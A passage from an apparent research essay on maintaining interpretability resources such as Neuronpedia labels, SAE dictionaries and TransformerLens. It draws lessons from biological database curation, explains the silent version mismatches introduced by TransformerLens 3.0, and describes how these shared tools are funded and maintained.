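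Swiss-Prot's expert review produces very low error rates, as Schnoes and colleagues found for enzymes, but it leaves most proteins out. In May 2012 Swiss-Prot had 20,215 human proteins and only 43 from the grey short-tailed opossum, a common laboratory animal. TrEMBL, whose entries are unreviewed, had 32,893 opossum proteins, so biologists who studied opossums had to rely almost entirely on it. Expert review of latent labels would probably have the same drawback. If reviewers started with latents for deception and other safety topics, people working on anything else would still depend on the labelling model.

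### Marking the evidence instead of removing the annotation

The Gene Ontology keeps uncertain annotations but gives each one an evidence code. IDA, for "inferred from direct assay", means a curator found a direct experimental test in a paper. ISS means the annotation is based on similarity to another sequence or structure, and IEA means software assigned it without a curator checking it individually. Users can choose which kinds of evidence to accept. For example, someone testing a new prediction method can leave out annotations that came from other prediction methods.

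The codes are less useful for ranking annotations by quality, and the Gene Ontology's guidance warns against using them that way. *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* (2012) checked older IEA annotations against experimental results that curators recorded later. Overall, the automatic annotations were about as reliable as those curators had inferred without experimental evidence, although reliability varied considerably between methods and organisms. A user who discards everything marked IEA therefore loses many annotations and may gain less accuracy than expected.

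### Automatic detectors

Software can look for suspicious records in databases too large for people to read. MisPred (Nagy and Patthy, 2013) checks whether a protein sequence conflicts with what biologists know about proteins. For instance, it flags a protein if one part of it works only outside the cell but the sequence has no signal that would get it there. It also flags a protein whose gene seems to lie on two different chromosomes, which usually means software has joined two genes by mistake.

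Nagy and Patthy ran MisPred on proteins from 19 animal species. It flagged 3.8% of Swiss-Prot's 59,000 proteins, 6.7% of RefSeq's 374,046 and 11.0% of TrEMBL's 598,362. Databases with more expert review had a smaller share of flagged proteins, but a flag isn't proof of an error, because a few real proteins break MisPred's rules. Nagy and Patthy don't report how many flagged sequences were later corrected. MisPred stores each sequence as tested, because some databases keep a protein's identifier when they replace its sequence, and a reader who looked up a flagged protein there might find only the corrected version.

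Other detectors look for annotations that don't belong together. Kaplan and Linial (2005), in *Automatic detection of false annotations via binary property clustering*, grouped proteins by their other annotations, assuming that a protein with a false annotation has little else in common with the proteins that truly share it. The method separated the true cases from the false ones in 227 of 327 tests (69%). However, the method builds its groups step by step, and they counted a test as successful if the separation was right at any step. The best single rule for choosing the step automatically worked in 65% of cases and only narrowed the choice to the last two steps, so a fully automatic version would find fewer errors.

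A record can also contradict the paper it came from. Bouadjenek and colleagues compared the descriptions in GenBank records with the articles they cite. One record listed a gorilla as the source of a sequence, although the article was about chimpanzees, and GenBank removed the record. Another, which was still in use, listed a piece of laboratory DNA as pDMK3 instead of pDMK2, the name in its article. In a group of records that resembled known bad ones, one in four was inconsistent with the articles it cited.

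The records that GenBank removed were on average only about a month old. Either it takes about a month to notice a problem, or curators mostly check new records. In both cases, an error that survives its first month is likely to stay. An earlier detector by the same team, trained on records with known faults, found at most 30% of the faulty records, and at most one in ten of the records it flagged was faulty.

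Goudey and colleagues propose combining such checks across databases. A sequence in GenBank may have related records in RefSeq, TrEMBL and elsewhere, and if these describe its function differently, at least one needs rechecking. The links between records also make errors harder to correct, because the same error may need fixing in several databases, and an update to one record doesn't always reach the records that depend on it.

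Similar checks for latents would take few resources. A program could compare a latent's label with the words the latent promotes, with labels from other models, and with the label of the closest matching latent in a dictionary trained from another seed. Disagreement would help people decide which latents to test first, though it wouldn't show which label is wrong.

### Corrections that don't reach the literature

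Even a well-known correction may have little effect on published papers. The best-documented case concerns cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories grow for years and share. Fast-growing cells sometimes get into another culture and take it over. HeLa cells, which came from a cervical cancer, have done this many times. The HEp-2 line, for example, consists of HeLa cells, though researchers long believed it came from a cancer of the larynx.

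The International Cell Line Authentication Committee keeps a public register of misidentified cell lines. *The Ghosts of HeLa* (Horbach and Halffman, 2017) used this register to find 32,755 articles reporting research on misidentified cells, and estimated that half a million other papers cited them. The number of new articles wasn't falling, although biologists had known about the problem for decades. Not all of the articles reach wrong conclusions, since some experiments would work with almost any human cell. But readers can't easily tell which articles are affected without a warning, so Horbach and Halffman called for a system to notify them.

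A later study suggests that warnings work better when researchers see them while writing. Some journals ask authors to give a standard identifier for every cell line, and the website where they look these up also warns them about problem lines. In 2019 Zeljana Babic and colleagues text-mined about 150,000 articles and estimated that 8.6% of the cell lines in them were on the list of problematic lines. In 634 papers that used the identifiers, the figure was 3.3%. Authors who look up identifiers may also be more careful in other ways, so the warnings may not account for the whole difference.

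Interpretability papers could have the same problem. If Neuronpedia corrected a label, papers that quoted the old one would stay as they are. Some would need no correction. For example, a steering result still holds if the label was wrong, as long as the explanation of the result doesn't rely on the label. Readers would have to work out which papers were affected.

### How people correct labels and dictionaries now

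Users usually correct a label on Neuronpedia by adding another one. Each latent's page lists explanations and has a button for generating a new one and a space for comments. As in the museum system, the old label can stay beside the new one. But adding a label doesn't establish that the old one was wrong, and a visitor who sees two labels has to choose between them.

People have written labels too. Lin reports that an early version of Neuronpedia, a game, collected more than 10,000 explanations from users, and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The scores have the weaknesses described earlier, so they don't prove that the human explanations were better, but the number of explanations does show that volunteers will write labels if the task is enjoyable. Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024 to concentrate on tools for researchers.

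Users can report bugs on GitHub, where Lin said in 2025 that the team would also list known issues. This is better than what many biologists had in 2008, when Dan Bolser complained in the mailing-list thread about GenBank of not knowing a single molecular biology database with a public bug tracker. A bug tracker works well for a fault that affects a whole dictionary, but it is less suitable for labels because few people will open an issue about one latent among tens of millions.

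Neuronpedia does not appear to have a public change log for labels, a way to notify researchers whose papers cite a latent, or a procedure for retracting a label. Lin promised more caution and better documentation for significant changes, but was referring mainly to changes in the database's structure. Anyone can download Neuronpedia's data and run a private copy of the site. A correction on the public site won't reach these copies unless their owners import the data again.

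The rules for dictionaries are close to GenBank's. Anyone can start a discussion or propose a change on a release's Hugging Face page, but only the owner can accept the change. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of the files, so users who check can see that a file has changed, though not necessarily why.

Documented cases of a team withdrawing a faulty public dictionary and replacing it are hard to find. This is weak evidence that the dictionaries are sound, because researchers have no agreed test for deciding that a dictionary is faulty. Developers usually release a better suite and leave the old one online. The first Gemma Scope suite, for example, is still available and in use.

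The nearest documented case involves the explanations of GPT-2 neurons that OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI later reported on the project's GitHub page that it had run the models with a slightly different activation function from the original, so the recorded activations were slightly off. It also gave the typical size of the error, which helped users judge whether their work was affected. But the notice could only help people who returned to that page, and others had already built on the release, including Neuronpedia, which began with OpenAI's data and code.

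### A label record that people could correct

Latent 25956 in a dictionary for Pythia-70M shows what a better record would need. Neuronpedia gives it a label about "funding and support efforts for a research initiative". This label is doubtful because the latent is active on 3.3% of tokens, about one in 30, which seems far too often for such a narrow subject, and most of the tokens it promotes are spaces and line breaks. The page lists no activating examples, so visitors can't check the label against them.

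| Field | What a full record would contain | What the page shows now |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Model, dictionary and index, plus a number for the label itself | Model, dictionary and index |
| Revisions | The exact versions of the model and dictionary files | Names without versions |
| Hook point | blocks.2.hook_mlp_out | The same |
| Labelling model and prompt | gpt-4o-mini and "oai_token-act-pair", with versions and a date | Both names, without versions or a date |
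| Evidence type | Automatic, from activating examples, with a link to them | Only what the recipe's name implies |
| Score and baseline | The label's score and the best score without the label, on the same passages | Neither |
| Source | The person or program that requested the label | "@bot" |
| History | Every earlier label, with the reason for each change | None |

Neuronpedia therefore has about half of this information. It also stores scoring runs for some other latents. Most of the missing fields would be easy to fill in, because a program could save them when it creates the label. The baseline would take only slightly more work.

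A correction might then go like this, with invented results. Revision 1 is the current label, with the evidence type "automatic, untested". A researcher runs the model on new text, finds that the latent is mostly active on runs of spaces, and attaches the passages to the label's record. The record's status changes to "disputed", and a warning appears wherever the label does, including in search results. Someone then proposes "spaces and line breaks" as revision 2. On fresh passages, it has a balanced accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for the old label and 0.60 for the best rule that ignores the label. Revision 2 becomes the current label, with the evidence type "tested on new text". Revision 1 stays in the history but no longer appears in searches for "research funding".

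The evidence types could work like the Gene Ontology's evidence codes. Besides "automatic, untested" and "tested on new text", they could include "tested by steering", "checked by a person" and "copied from another latent". A label could have several types, since a test on new text shows when a latent is active and steering shows what it does. As with the Gene Ontology's codes, the types wouldn't be a ranking, because a person's quick look at ten examples may be weaker evidence than a good automatic test.

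Papers would need to cite the revision as well as the latent. A program could then search for papers that cite revision 1 and tell their authors about the change. Neuronpedia could also show the warning when someone copies the identifier, roughly as the cell-line website does.

Someone would still have to decide which label to keep. Tests could settle clear cases, such as this hypothetical one. Because scores vary so much between random draws of passages, a new label should replace the old one only if it scores higher on several draws. If neither label consistently scores higher, the record could show both.

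## What breaks when models, dictionaries or software change version?

A label can stop fitting its latent even if nobody edits it. The label describes when the latent was active in one setup, and a later user may use a slightly different model, dictionary or library.

### What has to match

For a published latent to mean the same thing later, at least eight parts of the setup have to match.

| Part | Example of a change | Likely effect |
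|---|---|---|
| Model revision | The developer uploads corrected weights under the same name | Activations shift throughout the model |
| Tokenizer | The software stops adding a start-of-text token | The model processes a different input |
| Weight processing | The library stops centring the weights | Some latents become more or less active |
| Hook point | The same name refers to another place in the layer | The dictionary receives the wrong activations |
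| Normalisation | The user leaves out a rescaling step that the dictionary needs | The wrong latents are active |
| Dictionary file | A name like "canonical" comes to stand for another file | The index refers to an unrelated latent |
| Label set | Neuronpedia relabels the dictionary | Readers can't find the label that a paper quoted |
| Library version | A new release has different defaults | Any of the above |

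Most of these mismatches don't cause an error message. According to SAELens, its SAEs work on any activations of the right length, from any source. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, so the library would run a Llama dictionary on Qwen activations and return a list of active latents. The user would notice the mistake only by checking something else, such as the reconstruction error. Changes that make old code crash, like some in SAELens version 6, do less harm because users can't overlook them.

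Public records cover only some of the eight parts. Neuronpedia's configuration summary for a GPT-2 small dictionary lists the file, hook point, data type, training text and context length, but not the model revision or the weight processing. The file comes from a second upload, *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, in which jbloom posted the weights in a new form so that people could load them without old code. Anyone who starts from a paper citing the earlier files has to work out that both uploads contain the same dictionary.

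The same software version can give different results on different operating systems. Bal trained and audited the same toy SAEs on Linux and Windows, using PyTorch 2.13.0 on both. In one SAE, which Bal had deliberately degraded, 18 features had a closely matching latent on Linux, and three of those latents never fired for their feature. On Windows the counts were 19 and four. The two builds of PyTorch round the last digit of some calculations differently, and one feature was close enough to the cutoffs for this to change both counts. The counts for the well-trained SAE didn't change, so rounding is probably a minor problem for good dictionaries.

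### TransformerLens 3.0

The clearest recent case of a changed default is TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026. Earlier versions rebuilt every model in the library's own standard implementation. This let researchers run the same analysis code on any supported model, but adding an architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from the original was a possible bug. The new version keeps the Hugging Face implementation and adds hook points to it (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). This let the library support 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

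The old loader also rewrote the weights by default to make some analyses easier, without changing the model's predictions. The new loader leaves the weights as the developer published them. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this as the biggest behavioural change.

One of the old steps was centring. It relies on LayerNorm, an operation that some models apply every time they read from the residual stream:

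$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{s} \odot w + b$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the entries of $x$, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, $s$ is the spread of the entries, and $w$ and $b$ are a learned scale and offset. The first step subtracts the average, so adding the same number to every entry of $x$ does not affect the model. *Further comments*, a set of technical notes on TransformerLens, explains that the library can therefore remove the average in advance by centring every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

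An SAE usually has no such step. It multiplies the residual stream by its encoder weights directly, so the average does affect it. Suppose that the residual stream has just three entries, (4, 1, 1), and that a latent has encoder weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a threshold of 1. On the raw activations it gets

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.5$$

and fires. The average of the three entries is 2, so centring turns them into (2, −1, −1). The latent now gets

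$$0.5 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.5$$

and stays off.

With version 3.0 the mistake usually goes in the other direction. Someone trained a dictionary on centred activations under the old default, and a new user gives it raw ones. The latent that should stay off at 0.5 gets 2.5 and fires. In general, the two values differ by the average activation times the sum of the encoder weights $e$:

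$$e \cdot x - e \cdot (x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}) = \bar{x} \sum_i e_i$$

In the example this is 2 × 1 = 2. A latent whose encoder weights sum to zero would be unaffected, but training on centred activations doesn't push the sum towards zero, because the sum has no effect there. The size of the problem in a real dictionary depends on both factors, which anyone with the model and the dictionary can measure.

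Centring applies only to models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Most newer models use RMSNorm, which rescales activations without subtracting their average. Sebastian Raschka lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Gemma and OLMo among the families that use it. In these models the average affects the predictions, and the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* shows that the old loader skipped centring and gave a warning. The centring problem therefore affects the many dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small, but not Gemma Scope, Llama Scope or Qwen-Scope.

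Folding, another of the old loader's steps, can also matter for the newer families, because the loader applied it to RMSNorm models too. It moves the learned scale $w$ out of the normalisation and into the weights of the next layer. If one entry is 1.5 after normalisation but before scaling, and its scale is 2, a hook point just after the normalisation gives 3 with raw weights and 1.5 with folded ones. Folding therefore affects a transcoder that takes the normalised MLP input, but not SAEs on the residual stream, which folding leaves unchanged.

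A compatibility mode restores the old processing with one extra line of code. It changes the weights in place, and users can't undo it without reloading the model. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* also warns against running it twice, because that repeats the subtractions. People often run notebook code out of order, so it may be hard to tell afterwards which weights produced a result.

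Hook names changed as well. The hook for the residual stream before block 8 used to be called "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre" and is now "blocks.8.hook_in". The old names still work because an alias layer translates them into the new ones. Larson expects the alias layer to last through all 3.x releases but lists it as a candidate for removal in version 4.0. The developers also intend to remove the old loader in the next major version. When both are gone, the code behind many existing papers will run only with an older version of the library.

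The documentation is inconsistent about when the aliases work. Larson and the migration guide say that old names work immediately, while the compatibility page says they work only after the user turns on compatibility mode. A user whose old names fail may turn the mode on to get them back and unintentionally centre and fold the weights. The "no_processing" setting restores the names and leaves the weights raw, but users have to know about it.

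A name can also refer to different places in different models. In compatibility mode, several names for the inputs to attention and the MLP normally refer to the residual stream before normalisation. In OLMo 2 and some other models that normalise at a different point, they refer to the residual stream after attention.

The new default is still an improvement for most users. TransformerLens activations now match those from Hugging Face's software, which makes it easier to combine tools. The developers test each architecture's outputs against the original, and they announced the change and wrote instructions for adapting old code. But a paper's methods section now needs more detail than "we used TransformerLens" for readers to know which activations were analysed.

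### From a base model to its chat version

Training a suite of dictionaries for every version of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use a base model's dictionaries on the chat version, as *When Safety Speaks a Language* did with Gemma 2. Several groups have tested how well this works by measuring how much a dictionary's reconstruction worsens the model's predictions.

Google DeepMind generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed their activations with dictionaries trained on the base model and on the chat model. The base dictionaries increased prediction loss only slightly more than the chat dictionaries. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a base dictionary for Gemma 2 2B added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's, a difference of less than 3%. That test used ordinary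 web text, so it doesn't show how well the dictionary handles conversations.

Google DeepMind's team speculates that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features. It may also add a few chat-specific ones, which would have little effect on next-word prediction. If so, a base dictionary could lack the features safety researchers want to study and the average loss would still hardly change.

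*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) continued training Gemma Scope dictionaries on chat data and found that this made little difference to the loss. However, the extra training improved how well the dictionaries reconstructed the refusal direction, which is linked to the model declining a request. The reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original direction for the chat dictionaries and 0.86 for the base ones. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the direction each accounts for, about 96% and 74%. The base dictionaries therefore miss about a quarter of a direction that matters a great deal for safety, although this is only one direction in one model family.

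How well an SAE transfers between model versions can also depend on the layer's depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and chat versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. It then inserted both sets of SAEs into the chat model, where they performed about equally well at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23 but differed clearly at layer 27, the deepest tested.

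In some studies, using one dictionary for several model versions is an advantage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined why training OpenAI models on narrow bad examples makes them misbehave more broadly. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to later versions. Each index refers to the same direction in every version, so they could see which latents became more active after the extra training. But a feature that appeared only during that training might have no latent of its own.

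Google DeepMind made each Gemma Scope 2 chat dictionary from a base one, so a reasonable first guess for a latent's counterpart is the one with the same index. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a free tool by Melissa Wessel that shows two Neuronpedia latents side by side, with a base and a chat latent from Gemma 3 4B as the example. A visual comparison is a sensible start, but the base label still needs a test on chat text, because the loss measurements above don't show whether labels transfer.

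### From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and 4

A new model generation is a much bigger change, because the developer trains a new network. Latent 3274 in a Gemma 3 dictionary has no connection with latent 3274 in a Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 dictionary. Often the old dictionary won't run on the new model, because the activations are a different size. For example, Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 numbers each, and Gemma 3 4B's have 2,560.

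The old findings remain true of the old model, and anyone who has kept its weights can check them. But people mostly want to know about the models in current use. To learn whether Gemma 4 also has the persona-related latent that Danilov and colleagues found in Gemma 3, someone would need a Gemma 4 dictionary for a suitable layer. They would then run the original prompts, pick out the latents that respond, and repeat the steering. They could reuse the prompts, procedure and hypothesis, but not the old latent's index, direction or label.

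Matching latents automatically would save some of this work. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) reviews the available methods. Most compare decoder directions, as the studies of seeds did. Gerasimov and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether they paired latents one to one or took the closest match. The two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%. Another method compares the activations on which each latent is active, giving more weight to those where it is strongly active. Crosscoders need no matching because they use one set of latents for every layer, and researchers can also train them on two models.

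Two latents with similar directions may still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore suggests also comparing how removing each latent's contribution changes the model's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, more of the matched pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6. The paper leaves open whether a latent that passes would also keep its label.

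Directions from two models can't be compared directly, since each model has its own activation space. Researchers have to compare how latents respond to the same text instead, as Lan and colleagues did for two sizes of Gemma 2. This comparison is harder across model generations if the tokenizer has changed, because the same sentence splits into different tokens.

There is some reason to expect matching latents. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared models by checking whether inputs that are close neighbours in one model's space are also neighbours in another's. The agreement was usually higher for SAE latents than for the original activations, especially between models that process different kinds of data, such as text and images. This is evidence of shared structure overall, but it doesn't identify the counterpart of any particular latent. No public table seems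 to map latents in the first Gemma Scope to latents in the second.

Repeating the experiment is therefore the most reliable option, and it is getting easier. Lin and colleagues describe a tool by Zach Goldfine that helps coding agents rerun published interpretability studies on other models. Goldfine's first attempt, still a draft, covers an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts and six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to nine billion parameters. If original papers released their prompts and success criteria in a standard form, much of the work of repeating studies on a new generation of models could become routine.

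### Genome builds and outdated annotations

Biologists have dealt with changing references for decades. GenBank and RefSeq add a version number to each accession number. NM_000546.6, for example, is the sixth version of a reference transcript for *TP53*, a gene that is often mutated in cancer. The number goes up when the sequence changes, but not when only the annotation does. Older versions stay available, so a paper that cites version 5 still identifies an exact sequence. Feature labels can also change while the dictionary stays the same, so dictionaries and labels need separate version numbers.

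The human reference genome also has numbered releases, called builds. The cancer mutation *BRAF* V600E is at position 140,453,136 on chromosome 7 in the 2009 build, GRCh37, and at 140,753,336 in the 2013 build, GRCh38. If a laboratory reported only the position, a reader using the other build would look up a base about 300,000 places away.

Programs such as liftOver, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, use an alignment of two builds to convert positions from one to the other. This works for most positions because both builds describe largely the same DNA, but it fails where the new build has removed, split or duplicated a region. Many clinical laboratories still kept using GRCh37 for years after 2013, partly because their existing results and databases depended on it. Researchers who stay with Gemma 2 have a similar reason, but no program can convert their results, because Gemma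 3 is a different network rather than a better description of the same one.

Updated definitions can change the conclusions of old experiments too. In the early 2000s, biologists often measured gene activity with microarrays, chips covered in short DNA probes. The manufacturer grouped the probes by gene, using what was known when it designed the chip. Manhong Dai and colleagues regrouped the probes according to newer databases and reanalysed the same measurements in *Evolving Gene/Transcript Definitions Significantly Alter the Interpretation of GeneChip Data* (2005). The lists of genes whose activity differed between conditions changed by about 30% to 50%. Dai and colleagues reasonably assumed that the newer definitions were more accurate, so the figure measures disagreement between the two analyses rather than a proven error rate.

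Many researchers keep using old annotations after better ones appear. Pathway analysis identifies biological processes that are unusually common among a list of genes from an experiment. In *Impact of Outdated Gene Annotations on Pathway Enrichment Analysis*, Lina Wadi and colleagues (2016) surveyed about 3,900 papers from 2015 that cited pathway analysis tools, and 67% cited outdated software. That software detected only 26% of the processes and pathways that current resources found, and its output would not have shown users what was missing.

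Someone who downloads Neuronpedia's labels and uses the same copy for years could have the same problem. The effect might be smaller, because a new labelling model rewrites existing labels, while gene databases also gained much new experimental knowledge. No one seems to have tested this by repeating an old interpretability analysis with new labels.

### Which practices carry over cheaply

Reporting exact versions takes very little effort. Hugging Face gives every upload a unique identifier, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* has a revision setting that makes the new loader fetch a particular upload. A paper could give these identifiers for the model and the dictionary, along with the library versions, the weight processing and the date of the labels.

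Publishing a small test file with each dictionary would be even more useful. The file would contain a few passages and the latent activations they should produce, so that users could run the passages and compare results. In the centring example, a user who got 2.5 where the file gives 0.5 would notice the mismatch even without knowing about centring. The same file would catch most errors in the tokenizer, hook point, normalisation or dictionary file. The comparison should allow for small rounding differences. Bal's own checks accept numbers within 0.01% on other machines, though models running at lower numerical precision would need a wider margin.

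Dai and colleagues could correct old results because the original measurements and the probe sequences still existed. Interpretability researchers can do the equivalent by keeping the prompts and the code that selected the latents, and by saving the directions of the few latents a paper relies on. With those directions, a reader could repeat the steering even if the dictionary went offline, and each direction in Gemma 3 4B takes up only about ten kilobytes.

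Bal also recommends retesting a latent's effects whenever someone retrains the dictionary. This takes more work than recording a version number, but far less than repeating a study, because only the latents that support a conclusion need retesting.

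## Who maintains and pays for these resources?

A shared artifact needs maintenance after its release, which includes running servers, answering questions, adapting code to new models and correcting labels. A handful of people have done most of this work for the most widely used interpretability tools, often with funding for a year or less at a time.

### Neuronpedia and SAELens

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game in which players explained the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin wanted it to become "the Wikipedia for neurons", according to its launch post, and designed it for people with no technical knowledge. Some of the data came from Neuroscope, a collection of neuron examples by Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

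Early funding came through Manifund, a website where people post funding requests and donors choose which to support. In 2023 Austin Chen, a regrantor (a donor who gives away other people's money), gave Lin $2,500 for a demo that already worked. Chen estimated that the same work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. Another funder approved $25,000.

The money ran out on 9 February 2024, and Lin began paying for the site personally while asking for $250,000 to cover a year of costs. The budget included about $90,000 for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, $3,000 a month for contractors, and $5,000 to $7,000 a month for living costs. Lin reported working more than 70 hours a week and "doing every role", including all the coding, design, bug fixing, testing and grant applications.

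The shortage also affected the data. Lin wanted to rescore all of a neuron's explanations whenever someone found a new passage that strongly activated it, but said this would need more resources. Without this rescoring, outdated labels could go unnoticed.

The appeal came as the site was changing from a game to a research tool. Joseph Bloom had trained SAEs for GPT-2 small, and he and Lin put the SAEs' roughly 295,000 latents on the site. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker that mostly supported small projects on AI risk, then paid for a year of work. Lin worked full time on engineering and design, while Bloom helped set the direction.

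In early 2025 Lin's team stopped most new development for two months to prepare the code for release. They open-sourced it on 31 March, along with the public data. If the organisation closed, another group could now take over the code and data, although it would have to pay for the servers itself.

By 2026, Neuronpedia listed Open Philanthropy (a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, Anthropic and the fund AISTOF among its supporters. Its home page gives no amounts, so visitors can't tell how much it depends on any one of them. Its parent organisation, Decode Research, also takes public donations through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor that receives money for projects that aren't charities themselves. Decode Research's donation page shows only one donor, David Chanin, who develops SAELens.

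SAELens has also changed maintainers. Bloom, who co-founded Decode Research, wrote it. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes SAELens and Neuronpedia as "the same organization", with Chanin as the library's active developer. Chanin became involved as Curt Tigges, the main team member with a research background, was leaving, which a funder regretted in a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*. The funder had asked Chanin to apply and covered the whole request. This helped the library's users, but it depended on one funder knowing whom to ask.

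Even a laboratory's release can depend on Decode Research, a small organisation. Google DeepMind trained the first Gemma Scope suite, but Decode Research sought a separate grant for the computing to make 40 million dashboards and label the latents (Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*). At the prices EleutherAI reported in 2024, the labels alone would have cost about $35,000 with Llama 3.1 or $227,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nanda, whose team had released the suite, suggested that Decode Research apply and expected to fund at least part of the grant.

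Gemma Scope 2 followed a similar pattern. Google released the weights in December 2025, but in late January 2026 Neuronpedia was still adding dashboards and labels for some of the models and expected to finish by mid-February. During those weeks, researchers could download all the dictionaries but couldn't look up a label for every latent.

### TransformerLens

TransformerLens has had at least four lead maintainers, including Nanda, who created it, and later Bloom and then Bryce Meyer. In 2025 Meyer asked for funding on Manifund to build what became the new model loader in version 3.0.

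Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor whom Meyer was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would let Meyer manage TransformerLens for the rest of the year. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who supported the appeal, counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Some of these projects may have been inactive, but the count suggests that many groups relied on a library whose funding was about to run out.

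Nanda paid for the first two months, and disclosed that he had created the library and was running projects that would benefit from the new loader. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded until the end of the year. By then the team had released a beta version that covered about 90% of the old library's uses.

Meyer stepped back soon afterwards, and Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson had worked with Meyer at a previous job. He had followed the new version since the summer of 2025 and contributed code since the autumn, so the two overlapped for several months, and he credits Meyer with helping to finish the release. But a library with hundreds of dependent projects can't count on its maintainer knowing someone suitable who has the time, as Meyer did.

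Bloom worked on all three tools, Neuronpedia relies heavily on SAELens, and Nanda created or helped to fund each tool. A list of Nanda's donations on Manifund includes the SAELens grant. These close ties helped the tools survive, because a funder who understands the software can act quickly and notice when a maintainer leaves. They also mean that a few people's decisions could affect most of the field's shared software at once.

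### Why grants rarely pay for maintenance

Both organisations raised money partly by promising something new. Meyer appealed for money to build a new loader, with any left over going to support the existing library. Decode Research's grant for Gemma Scope paid only for new dashboards and labels. A funder can easily check whether such work is finished. Correcting labels and answering users' questions have no obvious end, so they are harder to describe as a project.

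OpenRefine, a free program that researchers use to clean up messy data, has had the same difficulty. Its *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) reports that funders now tend to prefer narrow technical work with set milestones. The project considers it increasingly unlikely that available funding will cover the $140,000 to $160,000 a year it needs for a general-purpose developer. Meyer's $10,000 for two months works out to $60,000 a year, less than half that. TransformerLens may therefore have survived partly because a skilled person was willing to work for relatively little.

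Grantmakers can also close. In 2026 the LTFF's managers decided to step back and close the fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they considered other work more valuable, and that some of their favourite grants, including grants to individuals, had taken a lot of time and created legal risks for the fund's host charity. The LTFF funded Neuronpedia in 2024, when it was nearly a one-person project.

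The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers planned to spend about $2.8 million on existing applications and similar projects, and to give the other $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund aims mainly to support early-stage projects, usually with less than $150,000. EA Funds expects grants above $300,000 to be rare and thinks that other funders serve established organisations better. Existing organisations can apply with new projects, so Neuronpedia could apply for one, but it would have more trouble getting money to maintain the 50 million latents it already has.

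This gap doesn't mean AI safety is short of money. EA Funds cites an estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. A tiny share of that would pay for all three tools if a funder considered maintenance part of its job.

### What laboratories and companies provide

Laboratories can pay for artifacts that a small grant would not cover. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total to make Gemma Scope 2. The company believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. Neuronpedia's whole public collection is a little over five terabytes, about one twenty-thousandth of the data stored for Gemma Scope 2.

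A laboratory can also change its mind about a method. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. Its existing tools remained available, and it still released Gemma Scope 2 that December. In the announcement, Google DeepMind mentioned the change and said it hoped the suite would be useful to others. But people who depend on the dictionaries now rely on a team that gives the underlying research less priority than it used to.

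The Gemma 4 dictionaries on Neuronpedia's 2026 list of releases come from Chanin, not Google, and cover far less than a Gemma Scope suite. Google could still release a third suite, but if it doesn't, researchers who want full coverage will have to stay with Gemma 3 or find someone else to pay for the training.

Some company tools run only on the company's own servers. Goodfire launched Paint With Ember, an app for editing images by changing an image model's activations, and open-sourced the SAE behind it (Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*). Goodfire can withdraw the app at any time, but people who have downloaded the SAE can keep using it. Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary is safer still, because Neuronpedia also hosts it. For a researcher, released weights therefore matter much more than the quality of the hosted service.

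OpenAI Microscope depended on one company, which has since discontinued it. OpenAI launched the site in 2020 to show what each unit in several image-recognition networks responded to. Its images came from feature visualisation, which searches for an input that activates a unit strongly. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* credits Chris Olah with the version of the method behind the site. Olah later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. His team had linked many of the neurons in its published articles to their Microscope pages, so part of the evidence for those articles was on a website that only OpenAI could keep running.

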